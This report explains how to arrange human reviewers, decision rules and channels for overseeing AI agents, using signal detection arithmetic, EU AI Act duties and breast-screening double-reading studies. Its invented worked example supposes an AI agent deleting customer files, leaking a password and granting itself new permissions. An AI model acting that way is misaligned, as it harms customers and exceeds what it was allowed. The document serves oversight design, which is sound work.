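# Arranging human reviewers, tools and communication channels for the oversight of AI systems

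## What makes up an oversight arrangement

Human oversight of AI means having people watch what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. Hospitals, employers and public authorities rely on it to catch mistakes that remain after developers have tested a system, and European Union law will make it compulsory for some uses. An *oversight arrangement* consists of the reviewers and the tools, decision rules and communication channels they use to monitor the system and intervene. Even a capable reviewer can miss a harmful action if the screen doesn't show it, or see it and fail to stop it because the warning doesn't reach anyone with the power to act.

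Take a company that uses an AI agent, meaning an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. The agent completes 1,000 tasks and leaves a transcript of each, a step-by-step record of what it did. In 20 of them it did something harmful: it deleted a customer's files, say, or pasted a password into a public page. Two reviewers check the transcripts. Each of them, working alone, flags 80% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones. (The numbers are invented.)

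A *reviewer* is a person assigned to check an AI system's outputs or actions and to flag, correct or stop them. *Tools* show the system's work to the reviewer, and range from a plain transcript viewer to an automatic alert. A *decision rule* determines what happens after a flag, for instance whether one flag is enough to block a task. A *formal channel* is a communication route that the procedure prescribes, such as the form for entering a verdict, the weekly meeting, or the number to call when something looks dangerous. *Informal communication* is any exchange between reviewers that the procedure doesn't prescribe. For example, a reviewer might ask a colleague, in person or in a private chat, whether the system has been touching the billing folder in the colleague's batch too, or might overhear the colleague reacting to a transcript. A company can encourage or forbid such exchanges, and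 either choice affects what reviewers already believe when they open the next transcript.

### Review as signal detection

Psychologists analyse such tasks with signal detection theory, which separates how well a person can distinguish two kinds of case from how readily they raise the alarm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to monitoring AI systems. In its account, overseers gather cues until the evidence seems strong enough to act on.

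The theory starts from two proportions. The *hit rate* is the share of harmful cases that the reviewer flags, here 80%. The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases that the reviewer flags, here 5%. One reviewer therefore flags 0.80 × 20 = 16 harmful transcripts, misses the other 4, and wrongly flags 0.05 × 980 = 49 harmless ones. Only about one in four of the 65 flags is correct, even though the reviewer judges 95% of the harmless transcripts correctly, because harmless transcripts outnumber harmful ones by 49 to 1.

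To get from these rates to a measure of skill, the theory assumes that every transcript leaves the reviewer with some impression of danger. Impressions of harmless transcripts scatter in a bell curve around a low average, and impressions of harmful ones scatter in an equally wide bell curve around a higher average. The reviewer flags everything above a certain threshold. *Sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages, counted in standard deviations:

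d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z(p) gives the point on the standard bell curve that has a share p of the area to its left. Since z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.05) is −1.64, the reviewer's d′ is about 2.5. A reviewer who flagged harmful and harmless transcripts equally often would have a d′ of 0, no better than guessing.

The threshold is a separate matter. A reviewer whose sensitivity stays at 2.5 can still produce very different results by flagging more or less readily:

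| Flagging threshold | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Harmful transcripts caught (of 20) | False flags (of 980) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 56% | 1% | 11 | 10 |
| As in the example | 80% | 5% | 16 | 49 |
| Low | 90% | 11% | 18 | 112 |
| Very low | 95% | 20% | 19 | 196 |

A manager who hears that a reviewer caught 19 of 20 harmful transcripts learns little about that reviewer's skill without also knowing the false alarm rate.

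The right threshold depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. At the example's threshold, the curve for harmful transcripts is about 2.7 times as high as the curve for harmless ones. But there are 49 harmless transcripts for every harmful one, so the borderline cases include about 18 harmless transcripts (49 ÷ 2.7) for each harmful one. Lowering the threshold slightly would therefore add about 18 needless flags for each additional harmful transcript caught. That is probably not worthwhile if the agent only drafts marketing copy, but it is if the agent can wipe a live database, in which case the reviewer in the example is flagging too few transcripts.

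Raising sensitivity is better than lowering the threshold, because the reviewer catches more harmful transcripts without adding false flags. Suppose a clearer transcript viewer raised d′ from 2.5 to 3. With false alarms still at 5%, the hit rate would rise to 91% and the reviewer would catch 18 harmful transcripts instead of 16. Telling the reviewer to "be more careful" may only shift the threshold. How much a second reviewer helps depends largely on whether both reviewers miss the same transcripts.

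The model is idealised. Real impressions may not form two equally wide bell curves, and a reviewer may judge differently at five in the afternoon than at nine in the morning. The counts are also averages, and actual results vary by chance. A reviewer with a true hit rate of 80% would catch between 14 and 18 of the 20 harmful transcripts in about 84% of such batches, so one batch is very weak evidence of which of two reviewers is better. In ordinary operation nobody knows which transcripts are harmful, so an organisation that wants to know its hit rate has to plant known cases or check a sample much more thoroughly.

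### Automation bias

A reviewer's tools can lower the hit rate as well as raise it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) quotes an older psychological definition, in which people use the automated result "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A reviewer shows automation bias if they approve a transcript because a tool labelled it "safe", even though the transcript shows the command that deleted the files. The bias does harm when the tool is wrong, which is when the human check was supposed to help.

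*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in EU institutions, describes an experiment published in *Radiology* in 2023. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested classification from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, at every level of experience. They were using the AI as a diagnostic aid, and someone whose job was to oversee it might be more suspicious. Still, the two roles are similar, since both involve deciding whether to trust the AI's judgment or one's own.

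### Layers, loop and preconditions

Signal detection describes the judgement itself, but not who sees the flag, what they can do about it or who repairs the system afterwards. Computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers developed a fuller, general framework at a seminar on human oversight, held from 29 June to 4 July 2025 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, presents the framework as the seminar's main outcome, and Gaube and colleagues set it out in full in March 2026.

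The framework has two layers. The *task layer* consists of the job that the AI system does or assists, the system itself, any people who work with it, and the rules around its use. The *oversight layer* consists of the task of reducing risk, the overseers, their technology and the way their work is organised. In the transcript example, the agent and the programmers who give it jobs belong to the task layer, and the reviewers, their viewer and their reporting lines belong to the oversight layer. One person can have a role in both. For example, a radiologist who uses an AI tool to read head scans for bleeding is a user, and is also an overseer when they notice that the tool has missed something and override it.

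Oversight also happens at different speeds. In *real-time oversight*, someone halts, changes or overrides a single output before it does harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. In *systemic oversight*, someone looks across many cases and changes the system or how people use it, for example when a designer notices that accuracy is drifting and retrains the model. *Compliance oversight* enforces legal and contractual duties, as when a hospital's compliance officer uses patient reports to demand retraining. Transcript review counts as real-time oversight only if the agent waits for the verdict before it acts. A flag raised after an agent has deleted files can still help people restore them and prevent the next deletion.

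Overseers repeat the same loop at every speed. They monitor the task layer, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene, and the intervention changes what they see next. A flag comes early in this loop. Suppose 4 of the reviewer's 16 true flags sat in a queue until after the damage was done. The hit rate would still be 80%, but the arrangement would have stopped only 12 of the 20 harmful tasks. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so by their standard the relevant figure is the 12 tasks stopped rather than the 16 flagged.

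They name three preconditions for monitoring and two for intervention. Each can fail by itself:

| Precondition | What the overseer needs | A failure in the transcript example |
|---|---|---|
| Information availability | Relevant cues, in time | The transcript omits the command that deleted the files |
| Information detection | To notice the cues | The command is on line 2,300 and the reviewer skims |
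| Information interpretation | To read the cues correctly | The reviewer takes the deletion for routine clean-up |
| Oversight capability | Authority, skill, willingness and coordination | The reviewer has no permission to halt the agent |
| Intervention feasibility | An action that works in the situation | Halting the agent would take down a service that customers depend on |

The scheme builds on earlier work by Sterz and colleagues on when a single overseer can reliably reduce a risk. They argue that the person needs *causal power* over the system or its effects, *epistemic access* (enough knowledge of the risk and the remedy), *self-control* and *fitting intentions* (wanting to reduce the risk). Much of self-control depends on the job. If watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, the overseer lacks self-control through no personal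 fault.

Causal power is easy to leave out of an oversight arrangement. In 2020, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students ended up with lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS the group had no power to alter how the regulator applied the algorithm, so spotting unfair grades would not have enabled it to correct them.

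The framework is a careful way of listing what can go wrong, developed by people who know the research on automation. Gaube and colleagues tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, they identified a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the work to the other. These exercises described oversight arrangements but did not measure whether organisations that use the framework catch more harm. The template for recording an arrangement also omits informal communication, although it has entries for incident logs, escalation pathways and coordination with other teams.

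### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in fields such as education, hiring and credit scoring. A system can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk, while one that tidies a company's code probably would not.

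The Act divides the work between the *provider*, who develops the system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, who uses it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider either builds them into the system or identifies them for the deployer to carry out. Either way, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to stop the system in a safe state. These requirements are close to the Dagstuhl preconditions, but the Act sets no minimum hit rate.

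The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. They must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk within the meaning of the Act, they must suspend its use and tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. Deployers are otherwise free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's measures. Neither article regulates whether reviewers may talk to one another, so deployers can decide this unless the provider's measures cover it.

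Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, think the Act's division of duties between provider and deployer is poorly suited to automation bias. The provider must enable awareness of the bias, but the bias occurs among the deployer's staff, and its causes include motivation and the organisation of work, which the provider has little control over. Enforcement also looks difficult, because showing that a reviewer relied too much on a machine often requires knowing what the right decision would have been. The deployer's general duty to train and support overseers may close part of this gap, but that duty is loosely worded, and reviewers who are aware of the bias can still be affected by it.

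The Act sets a minimum number of reviewers for one use, remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces at a distance. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a system's identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, although a false match in these fields can do a person great harm. Recital 73, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that the two people may come from one or more organisations and may include the person operating the system. The article does not specify whether the second person may know the first one's verdict.

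None of these duties applies yet. Articles 14 and 26 were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 lawmakers postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Omnibus also allows the European Commission to limit Article 14, among other provisions, for Annex I products where sector law already gives at least equivalent protection. In the meantime, providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they do not have to guarantee any particular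 level of it.

Lawmakers gave the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the delay, and the standards for oversight still have to settle the hard question of how to check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to costly empirical evaluations of whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that the company with 1,000 transcripts had two trained reviewers and a stop button, but finding out that each reviewer misses four in twenty harmful transcripts would take an evaluation.

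## What a second reviewer adds

The company in the example has two reviewers, each of whom alone misses 4 of the 20 harmful transcripts. If both read all 1,000 transcripts, how many more harmful ones they catch depends on what the company does when they disagree and how often they miss the same transcript. The arithmetic is simplest if their mistakes are independent, meaning that one reviewer's miss doesn't make the other's more likely, though this is rarely true of real reviewers.

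### Three decision rules

The company could stop a task whenever either reviewer flags it. A harmful transcript then gets through only if both reviewers miss it, which happens with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The pair catches 96% of the 20 harmful transcripts, or 19.2 on average. But both reviewers pass a harmless transcript with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so the pair wrongly flags 9.75% of the 980 harmless transcripts, or about 96. One reviewer would wrongly flag about half as many.

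The company could instead stop a task only when both reviewers flag it. The pair then catches 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the harmful transcripts, or 12.8, with only about 2 false flags. One reviewer alone catches 16, so requiring both to agree weakens oversight, even though the company pays for twice as much review.

Under *arbitration*, a third person decides only the transcripts on which the two reviewers disagree. The two disagree on 32% of the harmful transcripts (6.4) and 9.5% of the harmless ones (93.1), so the arbitrator reads about 100. Suppose the arbitrator also has a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%, and errs independently of the other two. The arbitrator then flags 5.1 of the 6.4 harmful transcripts and 4.7 of the 93.1 harmless ones. Adding the transcripts that both reviewers flagged brings the total to 17.9 harmful ones caught and about 7 false flags.

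| Rule | Harmful transcripts caught (of 20) | False flags (of 980) | Readings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 16 | 49 | 1,000 |
| Either flag counts | 19.2 | 96 | 2,000 |
| Both must flag | 12.8 | 2 | 2,000 |
| Arbitration | 17.9 | 7 | about 2,100 |

Arbitration catches more harmful transcripts than a single reviewer and raises fewer false flags, but the arbitrator's assumed accuracy is probably too high, because transcripts that split two reviewers tend to be hard. If the arbitrator managed only a 60% hit rate and a 20% false alarm rate on them, the company would still catch 16.6 harmful transcripts with 21 false flags. Settling disagreements by coin toss would be the same as following one of the two reviewers at random, so it would match a single reviewer's 16 catches and 49 false flags. Arbitration therefore beats a single reviewer on both measures if the arbitrator flags more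 than half of the disputed harmful transcripts and fewer than half of the disputed harmless ones.

Adding a second reviewer also helps more than having one reviewer flag more readily. A single reviewer who flagged enough transcripts to catch 19.2 harmful ones would raise about 226 false flags, compared with 96 for the pair. To match the arbitration result, a single reviewer would need a sensitivity (d′) of about 3.7 instead of 2.5. A company can compare this improvement with what it would gain from other uses of the second salary, such as splitting the pile between two reviewers and having them spend twice as long on each transcript.

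### Which rule suits which harm

Economists have studied the same problem in firms and bureaucracies that choose investment projects. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways of arranging people who sometimes accept bad projects and sometimes reject good ones. In a *polyarchy*, either of two decision-makers can accept a project. In a *hierarchy*, a project goes ahead only if both levels approve it. If each person independently approves a project with probability p, the polyarchy accepts it with probability p(2 − p) and the hierarchy with probability p². The difference, 2p(1 − p), is the probability that exactly one of them approves.

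Hierarchy and polyarchy are easy to mix up here, because passing a transcript is an approval and flagging it is a rejection. A company that stops a task when either reviewer flags it is running a hierarchy, since the task needs both approvals. If it stops the task only when both reviewers flag it, it is running a polyarchy, since one approval is enough for the task to continue.

The two arrangements treat a case differently only when one reviewer flags it and the other doesn't, so the choice between them depends on how many of these mixed cases are harmful and how bad each kind of error is. In the example, the mixed cases are 93.1 harmless transcripts and 6.4 harmful ones, or about 14.5 to one. Letting either flag count is therefore better if letting a harmful task through is more than about 14.5 times as bad as needlessly stopping a harmless one. If only 2 of the 1,000 transcripts were harmful,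 the ratio would be about 148 to one. This agrees with a result Sah and Stiglitz derive for fixed error rates, that a polyarchy does better relative to a hierarchy as the mix of incoming projects improves.

Arbitration has a third reviewer read the transcripts on which the first two disagree, instead of treating them all alike. Compared with letting either flag count, it misses 1.3 more harmful transcripts but avoids 88 false flags, so a company should prefer the either-flag rule only if one missed harm is worse than about 69 false flags, leaving aside the arbitrator's pay. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extended the comparison to committees. If the arbitrator is as good as the other two reviewers, the result is the same as a majority vote in a committee of three, but the third reviewer reads about 100 transcripts instead of 1,000.

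These figures assume that the reviewers' own rates stay fixed, but the rule may change them. In the fuller version of the 1986 model, decision-makers choose their thresholds to suit the arrangement. Members of a polyarchy approve more cautiously than members of a hierarchy, because nobody will recheck their approvals and some of the projects they see have already been rejected elsewhere. In oversight, a reviewer whose flag alone can stop a task would flag less readily than one whose flag needs a colleague's support.

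That adjustment can reverse the ranking. In a case Sah and Stiglitz work out, where good projects gain as much as bad ones lose, the hierarchy does better when more than half of the projects are good. In the model, decision-makers calculate their thresholds rationally, but actual reviewers may simply put in less effort when they know a colleague will read the same transcript.

The wording of a rule also matters when messages can be lost. "Proceed if both approve" and "proceed unless one objects" lead to the same decisions if every message arrives. But under the first rule a lost approval delays a harmless task, while under the second a lost objection lets a harmful one through.

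### Double reading in breast screening

Studies of mammogram (breast X-ray) screening provide evidence from large-scale routine work, though the reviewers were looking for cancer rather than overseeing AI systems. In *double reading*, two trained readers examine each woman's mammograms and each decides whether to recall her for further tests. According to the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019), the two generally read independently, and programmes can send disagreements to a third reader or have the two readers discuss the case until they agree. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* notes that double reading with a third reader for disagreements is the European standard, while single reading is the norm in the United States.

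Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2018), in *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening*, analysed a year of routine records from 33 English screening centres, covering 805,206 women. All the centres used double reading and settled disagreements by arbitration, which here includes group consensus. The records allowed the researchers to compare three recall rates for the same women:

| Whose decision counts | Women recalled | Share of all women |
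|---|---|---|
| First reader only | 38,295 | 4.76% |
| Either reader | 49,857 | 6.19% |
| Both readers, with arbitration of disagreements | 32,863 | 4.08% |

The programme detected 7,055 cancers, of which 627 (8.9%) were spotted only by the second reader. As expected from the transcript arithmetic, counting either reader's flag raised the number of recalls, but arbitration then brought it down to 5,432 fewer than the first reader alone would have produced.

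The extra cancers that the second reader found were milder than the rest. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found that 30.5% of them were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread beyond the milk ducts, compared with 22.0% of the cancers that the first reader caught. The invasive ones averaged 14.2 mm, compared with 16.7 mm, and had reached fewer lymph nodes. Finding these cancers early may save lives, but some might never have caused trouble, and treating those would not have helped the women. A second reviewer of AI transcripts could likewise add mostly small harms if the severe cases are also the obvious ones. The higher hit rate would then overstate how much damage the company had avoided.

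The "first reader only" result is also hypothetical, because every first reader in the study knew that a colleague would look at the same images. Yee, in *Does double reading improve breast cancer screening?*, quotes the researchers' warning that a reader working alone might perform differently. A lone reader might take more care, in which case the comparison would overstate the benefit of double reading. Only 12 of the 33 centres hid the first verdict from the second reader, and a reader who can see a colleague's verdict may follow it.

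The English figures also don't include the number of cancers that arbitrators dismissed. *Screening-detected breast cancers*, a study of about 1.03 million Norwegian screenings, gives some idea of how many there might be. The two readers disagreed on 5.3% of the screenings, and recalls after these disagreements found 1,326 of the 5,611 cancers detected by screening, nearly a quarter. But among the 40,312 screenings dismissed at consensus meetings, 117 women developed cancer before their next screening. The decision to dismiss was right for the great majority of these women, and recalling all of them would have meant hundreds of recalls for each such cancer.

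When no arbitrator filters the second reader's flags, a second reading finds more cancers but also leads to more recalls. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (2018) covers 99,013 Dutch mammograms. The first reading led to 2,928 recalls and found 616 cancers. The second reader, who could not see the first verdict, recalled another 612 women and found another 82 cancers. That is about 7.5 recalls per additional cancer, compared with 4.8 per cancer for the first reader.

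In England, arbitration reduced recalls below the level of a single reader, but it doesn't always do so. The European Commission pooled four studies of double reading with arbitration or consensus and found about 8% more recalls than with single reading, though the margin of error included no change. It also pooled three studies of accuracy, all using film mammography. Double reading found 83% of cancers and single reading 75%, with wide, overlapping margins of error, and both cleared about 95% of the women without cancer. The Commission thought that double reading helps less experienced readers more. Because results vary, *Double reading in breast cancer screening* (Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 2020) classifies studies by the exact version of double reading that each programme used.

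Some arbitrators also review cases on which both readers agree. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a British evaluation of an AI system as a reader, used data from five screening services. Three arbitrated only disagreements, and two arbitrated every proposed recall. In the transcript example, sending every flag to the arbitrator would cut the false flags from 7 to 5, but it would also cut the harmful transcripts caught from 17.9 to 15.4. An arbitrator who is no better than the other two reviewers shouldn't be able to overrule both of them.

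A company cannot use the English study to predict how many harmful transcripts its second reviewer will catch. English readers must examine at least 5,000 mammograms a year, and biopsies later show which of the women they recalled had cancer. Reviewers of a new AI agent may have neither that practice nor that feedback, and an update to the agent can make what they have learned out of date. Screening also leaves time for arbitration, but there is no such time when an agent acts without waiting for the verdict. The decision rules work the same way in both settings because their effects follow from arithmetic, but the size of the benefit depends on how well the company's reviewers read transcripts and how similar their mistakes are.

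### When reviewers miss the same cases

Two readers of the same mammogram tend to miss the same cancers. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) used a larger set of records from the same English trial and added *interval cancers*, which screening did not detect but which came to light within three years. Among women whose second reader could not see the first reader's verdict, 4,123 had a cancer that was found at screening or within the three years. The first reader detected 3,066 of these and the second 3,226, so they missed about 26% and 22%. If their mistakes had been independent, both would have missed about 6% of the cancers, but 768, or 19%, remained undetected after both readings and any arbitration.

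Part of that gap has other causes. Arbitrators dismissed some cancers that one reader had flagged, and some tumours were probably too small to see at the screening or had not yet formed. Even so, the second reader clearly tended to miss the same cancers as the first.

The *correlation* between misses, written r, measures this tendency. It is 0 if the reviewers miss cases independently and 1 if they always miss the same ones. Score each reviewer 1 for missing a harmful transcript and 0 for catching it. If both have the miss rate q, each score has an average of q and a variance of q(1 − q). The probability that both miss is the average of the product of the two scores, which equals the product of their averages plus their covariance:

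P(both miss) = q² + r·q(1 − q)

With q = 0.2 and r = 0.5, this gives 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12. If a flag from either reviewer counts, the pair now misses 2.4 harmful transcripts and catches 17.6 rather than 19.2. When the first reviewer misses a harmful transcript, the second also misses it with probability 0.6, three times the usual rate. The second reviewer's extra catches fall linearly as the correlation rises, from 3.2 at r = 0 to 1.6 at r = 0.5 and none at r = 1. The same formula, adapted for two different miss rates, gives roughly r = 0.7 for the English readers, though the true figure is probably lower because of the dismissed and invisible cancers.

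Correlation also affects the other rules. The next table assumes that false alarms are as correlated as misses, and that the arbitrator still flags 80% of disputed harmful transcripts and 5% of disputed harmless ones.

| Rule | Caught, r = 0 | False flags, r = 0 | Caught, r = 0.5 | False flags, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 16 | 49 | 16 | 49 |
| Either flag counts | 19.2 | 96 | 17.6 | 72 |
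| Both must flag | 12.8 | 2 | 14.4 | 26 |
| Arbitration | 17.9 | 7 | 17.0 | 28 |

The results of every rule move closer to those of a single reviewer, and at r = 1 they would be the same. Arbitration produces far more false flags, because it accepts any decision the reviewers agree on, and they now agree on many of their mistakes. The number of disagreements also falls from about 100 to about 50. A manager could easily conclude that the reviewers had become more consistent and therefore better, when neither had improved.

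Adding more reviewers is a poor remedy. Suppose that each of n reviewers gives every transcript a danger score and the company flags those with a high average. Each score contains an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two reviewers have correlation r. The error in the average then has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. An average over m independent reviewers would have an error variance of σ²/m, so the group is worth

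m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent reviewers. At r = 0.5, two reviewers are worth 1.33, ten are worth 1.8, and no number of them is worth more than 2. At r = 0.2, ten reviewers are worth 3.6 and the ceiling is 5. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied the general problem and concluded that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

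Averaging scores does have an advantage over counting flags, since a yes-or-no verdict hides how worried each reviewer was. Under the bell-curve model, two independent reviewers who averaged their scores would catch 19.4 harmful transcripts with only 49 false flags, about half as many as under the either-flag rule. If their scoring errors had a correlation of 0.5, they would catch 17.8. (The correlation between scores is generally not the same number as the correlation between misses, so the two calculations are only roughly comparable.)

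### What makes errors similar, and what makes them differ

Reviewers who learned from the same guide share its gaps. If the guide covers deleted files and leaked passwords but not an agent that gives itself new permissions, both may miss that behavior. They also see the same evidence. If the transcript leaves out the command that deleted the files, adding more readers won't reveal it.

Reviewers' errors can be correlated even when the reviewers share only the cases they review. Suppose 16 of the 20 harmful transcripts are easy, so that any reviewer misses each with probability 0.05, and 4 are hard, with a miss probability of 0.8. The overall miss rate is still 20%. Two reviewers who never communicate, and whose lapses on any given transcript are independent, will both miss an average of 16 × 0.05² + 4 × 0.8² = 2.6 transcripts, compared with 0.8 if all the transcripts were equally difficult.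 The correlation between their errors is about 0.56. It is due entirely to the 4 hard transcripts, so keeping the reviewers in separate rooms would not reduce it.

Some critical systems run several versions of a program, written by separate teams, in the hope that the versions won't all fail at once. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, used a model to show that independently developed versions still fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends their model to teams that use different methods, where this difference makes joint failure less likely.

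The equivalent for reviewers is to choose people who find different transcripts hard. Suppose a database administrator and a security engineer each review the same 20 transcripts, and each finds 4 of them hard, but not the same 4. Each reviewer still misses 20% overall. Together they miss only 0.35 transcripts on average, so they catch 19.65, which is more than two independent reviewers would. The example is deliberately favourable, because actual specialists will share some hard cases, and some transcripts will be hard for everyone.

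For the same reason, the best second reviewer isn't always the most accurate one. Suppose a flag from either reviewer counts. If the second reviewer catches only 60% of harmful transcripts, but independently of the first, the pair catches 18.4. If the second catches 80%, but their catches have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's, the pair catches 17.6. The weaker reviewer is the better choice only if they don't raise many more false flags.

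There is little evidence that managers can find such pairs. In *Optimizing the pairs of radiologists that double read screening mammograms*, Gommers, Abbey and colleagues (2023) used about 3.6 million screening examinations from Sweden, England and Norway. They sorted readers by whether they detected many or few cancers and whether they flagged many or few women, then compared random pairing with six strategies for pairing similar or opposite readers. None of the strategies made a significant difference in any country. In England, for example, random pairs flagged 9.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations, and the six strategies flagged between 8.9 and 9.4.

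This is evidence against pairing people by their overall rates, which is the information most organisations would have. It is weaker evidence against pairing by expertise, because two readers with the same detection rate may miss quite different cancers. A programme also has to use all its readers, so forming some strong pairs can leave weak ones elsewhere. Gommers and colleagues cite an earlier laboratory study in which better-chosen pairs did improve accuracy, and they call for data in which every radiologist reads every examination.

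A company can collect data of that kind on a small scale by planting known harmful transcripts and giving the same ones to both reviewers. It then compares the share that both miss with the product of their separate miss rates. Twenty planted transcripts would be too few, because the expected number missed by both is about 0.8 if their errors are independent and 2.4 at r = 0.5, and chance could easily hide that difference. With 200, the expected numbers are 8 and 24. Some of the planted transcripts have to be as hard as the real ones, because a set of easy cases will make almost any two reviewers look independent.

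## How workload and shared responsibility affect reviewers' effort

In the calculations for pairs, each reviewer always flagged 80% of harmful transcripts. But the hit rate depends partly on how carefully the reviewer reads. Reviewers may read less carefully because their attention fades during a long session (a *vigilance decrement*) or because harmful cases are so rare that they stop expecting any. They may also leave some of the work to a colleague. Putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone is called *social loafing*, and a company takes on this risk when it adds a second reviewer.

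Each cause needs a different remedy. Shorter sessions would help a tired reviewer, but not one who is relying on a colleague. In ordinary work the causes are hard to tell apart because they occur together. A reviewer may have read for hours, found almost nothing harmful and known all along that someone else was reading the same transcripts. Experiments can separate the causes by changing one condition and keeping the rest constant.

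### Fading attention

The largest test comes from breast screening rather than AI oversight. Diagnostic Imaging's *Effect of Order of Readings on Breast Cancer Detection Rate* (2016) summarises the trial, which British researchers published in *JAMA*. The trial involved 360 readers and 1,194,147 women, and the typical batch contained 35 women's mammograms. Two people read each batch. In one group, both readers went through the batch in the same order, so they reached the last images after equally long sessions. In the other group, they read in opposite orders.

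If attention fades over a batch, pairs of readers who work through it in opposite orders should find more cancers, because one of them is fresh for each image. Pairs who read in opposite orders found 5,272 cancers among 596,642 women (0.88%), and pairs who read in the same order found 5,212 among 597,505 (0.87%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The trial is good evidence that changing the order doesn't help much, but weaker evidence that individual readers stay alert. Suppose two reviewers read the same batch of transcripts, each one's miss rate rises steadily from 10% at the start to 30% at the end, and a harmful transcript is caught if either flags it. If their errors are otherwise independent, they catch 95.7% of harmful transcripts when they read in the same order and 96.3% when they read in opposite orders. In the trial, a gain of that size would have meant fewer than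 40 extra cancers detected, while the difference between two groups this large has a standard deviation of about 100 by chance. Even a tripling of each reader's miss rate within a batch could therefore have gone unnoticed. The batches were also short, so the trial is little evidence of how well someone reads their three-hundredth transcript of the day.

### Rare harms

Even an alert reviewer can miss a harmful action because they don't expect one. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, reviews research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in automated systems that seldom fail. Researchers call the underlying problem *automation complacency*, meaning that people monitor a system too little, typically because it has been so reliable. Someone who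 approves an AI agent's commands one at a time faces the same difficulty if nearly all of them are harmless.

However, a reviewer's hit rate on rare harms can fall even when their effort hasn't. If harmful transcripts become ten times rarer and each kind of mistake remains as serious as before, a reviewer has good reason to flag less readily, which lowers both the hit rate and the false alarm rate. A reviewer who has started to skim instead becomes worse at telling harmful transcripts from harmless ones. An organisation needs both rates to distinguish between these causes.

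### Two people monitoring one machine

Psychologists at the Technische Universität Berlin have studied social loafing among people who monitor automation. In Cymek, Jahn and Manzey's *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), 36 participants, all but one of them students, worked in a simulated chemical plant control room. They had to simultaneously order chemicals, exchange coolant and monitor an automated system that diagnosed the state of reaction chambers. To check a diagnosis fully, they had to open two readings, such as temperature and pressure.

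Some participants did all three tasks alone. Others believed that a crewmate at the next workstation was monitoring the same system, and knew that only the team's performance would count. A check by either person earned credit for both. Walls separated the workstations, and participants were not supposed to talk. Over 144 diagnoses, people working alone made an average of 112 full checks, and people with a crewmate made 85.

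The automation never failed for either group, and both groups worked for about 48 minutes. The difference in checking must therefore come from sharing the task, including the team scoring that went with it. The trends over time support this. Fading attention would have affected both groups, but people working alone made slightly more checks as the session went on, while those with a crewmate made slightly fewer.

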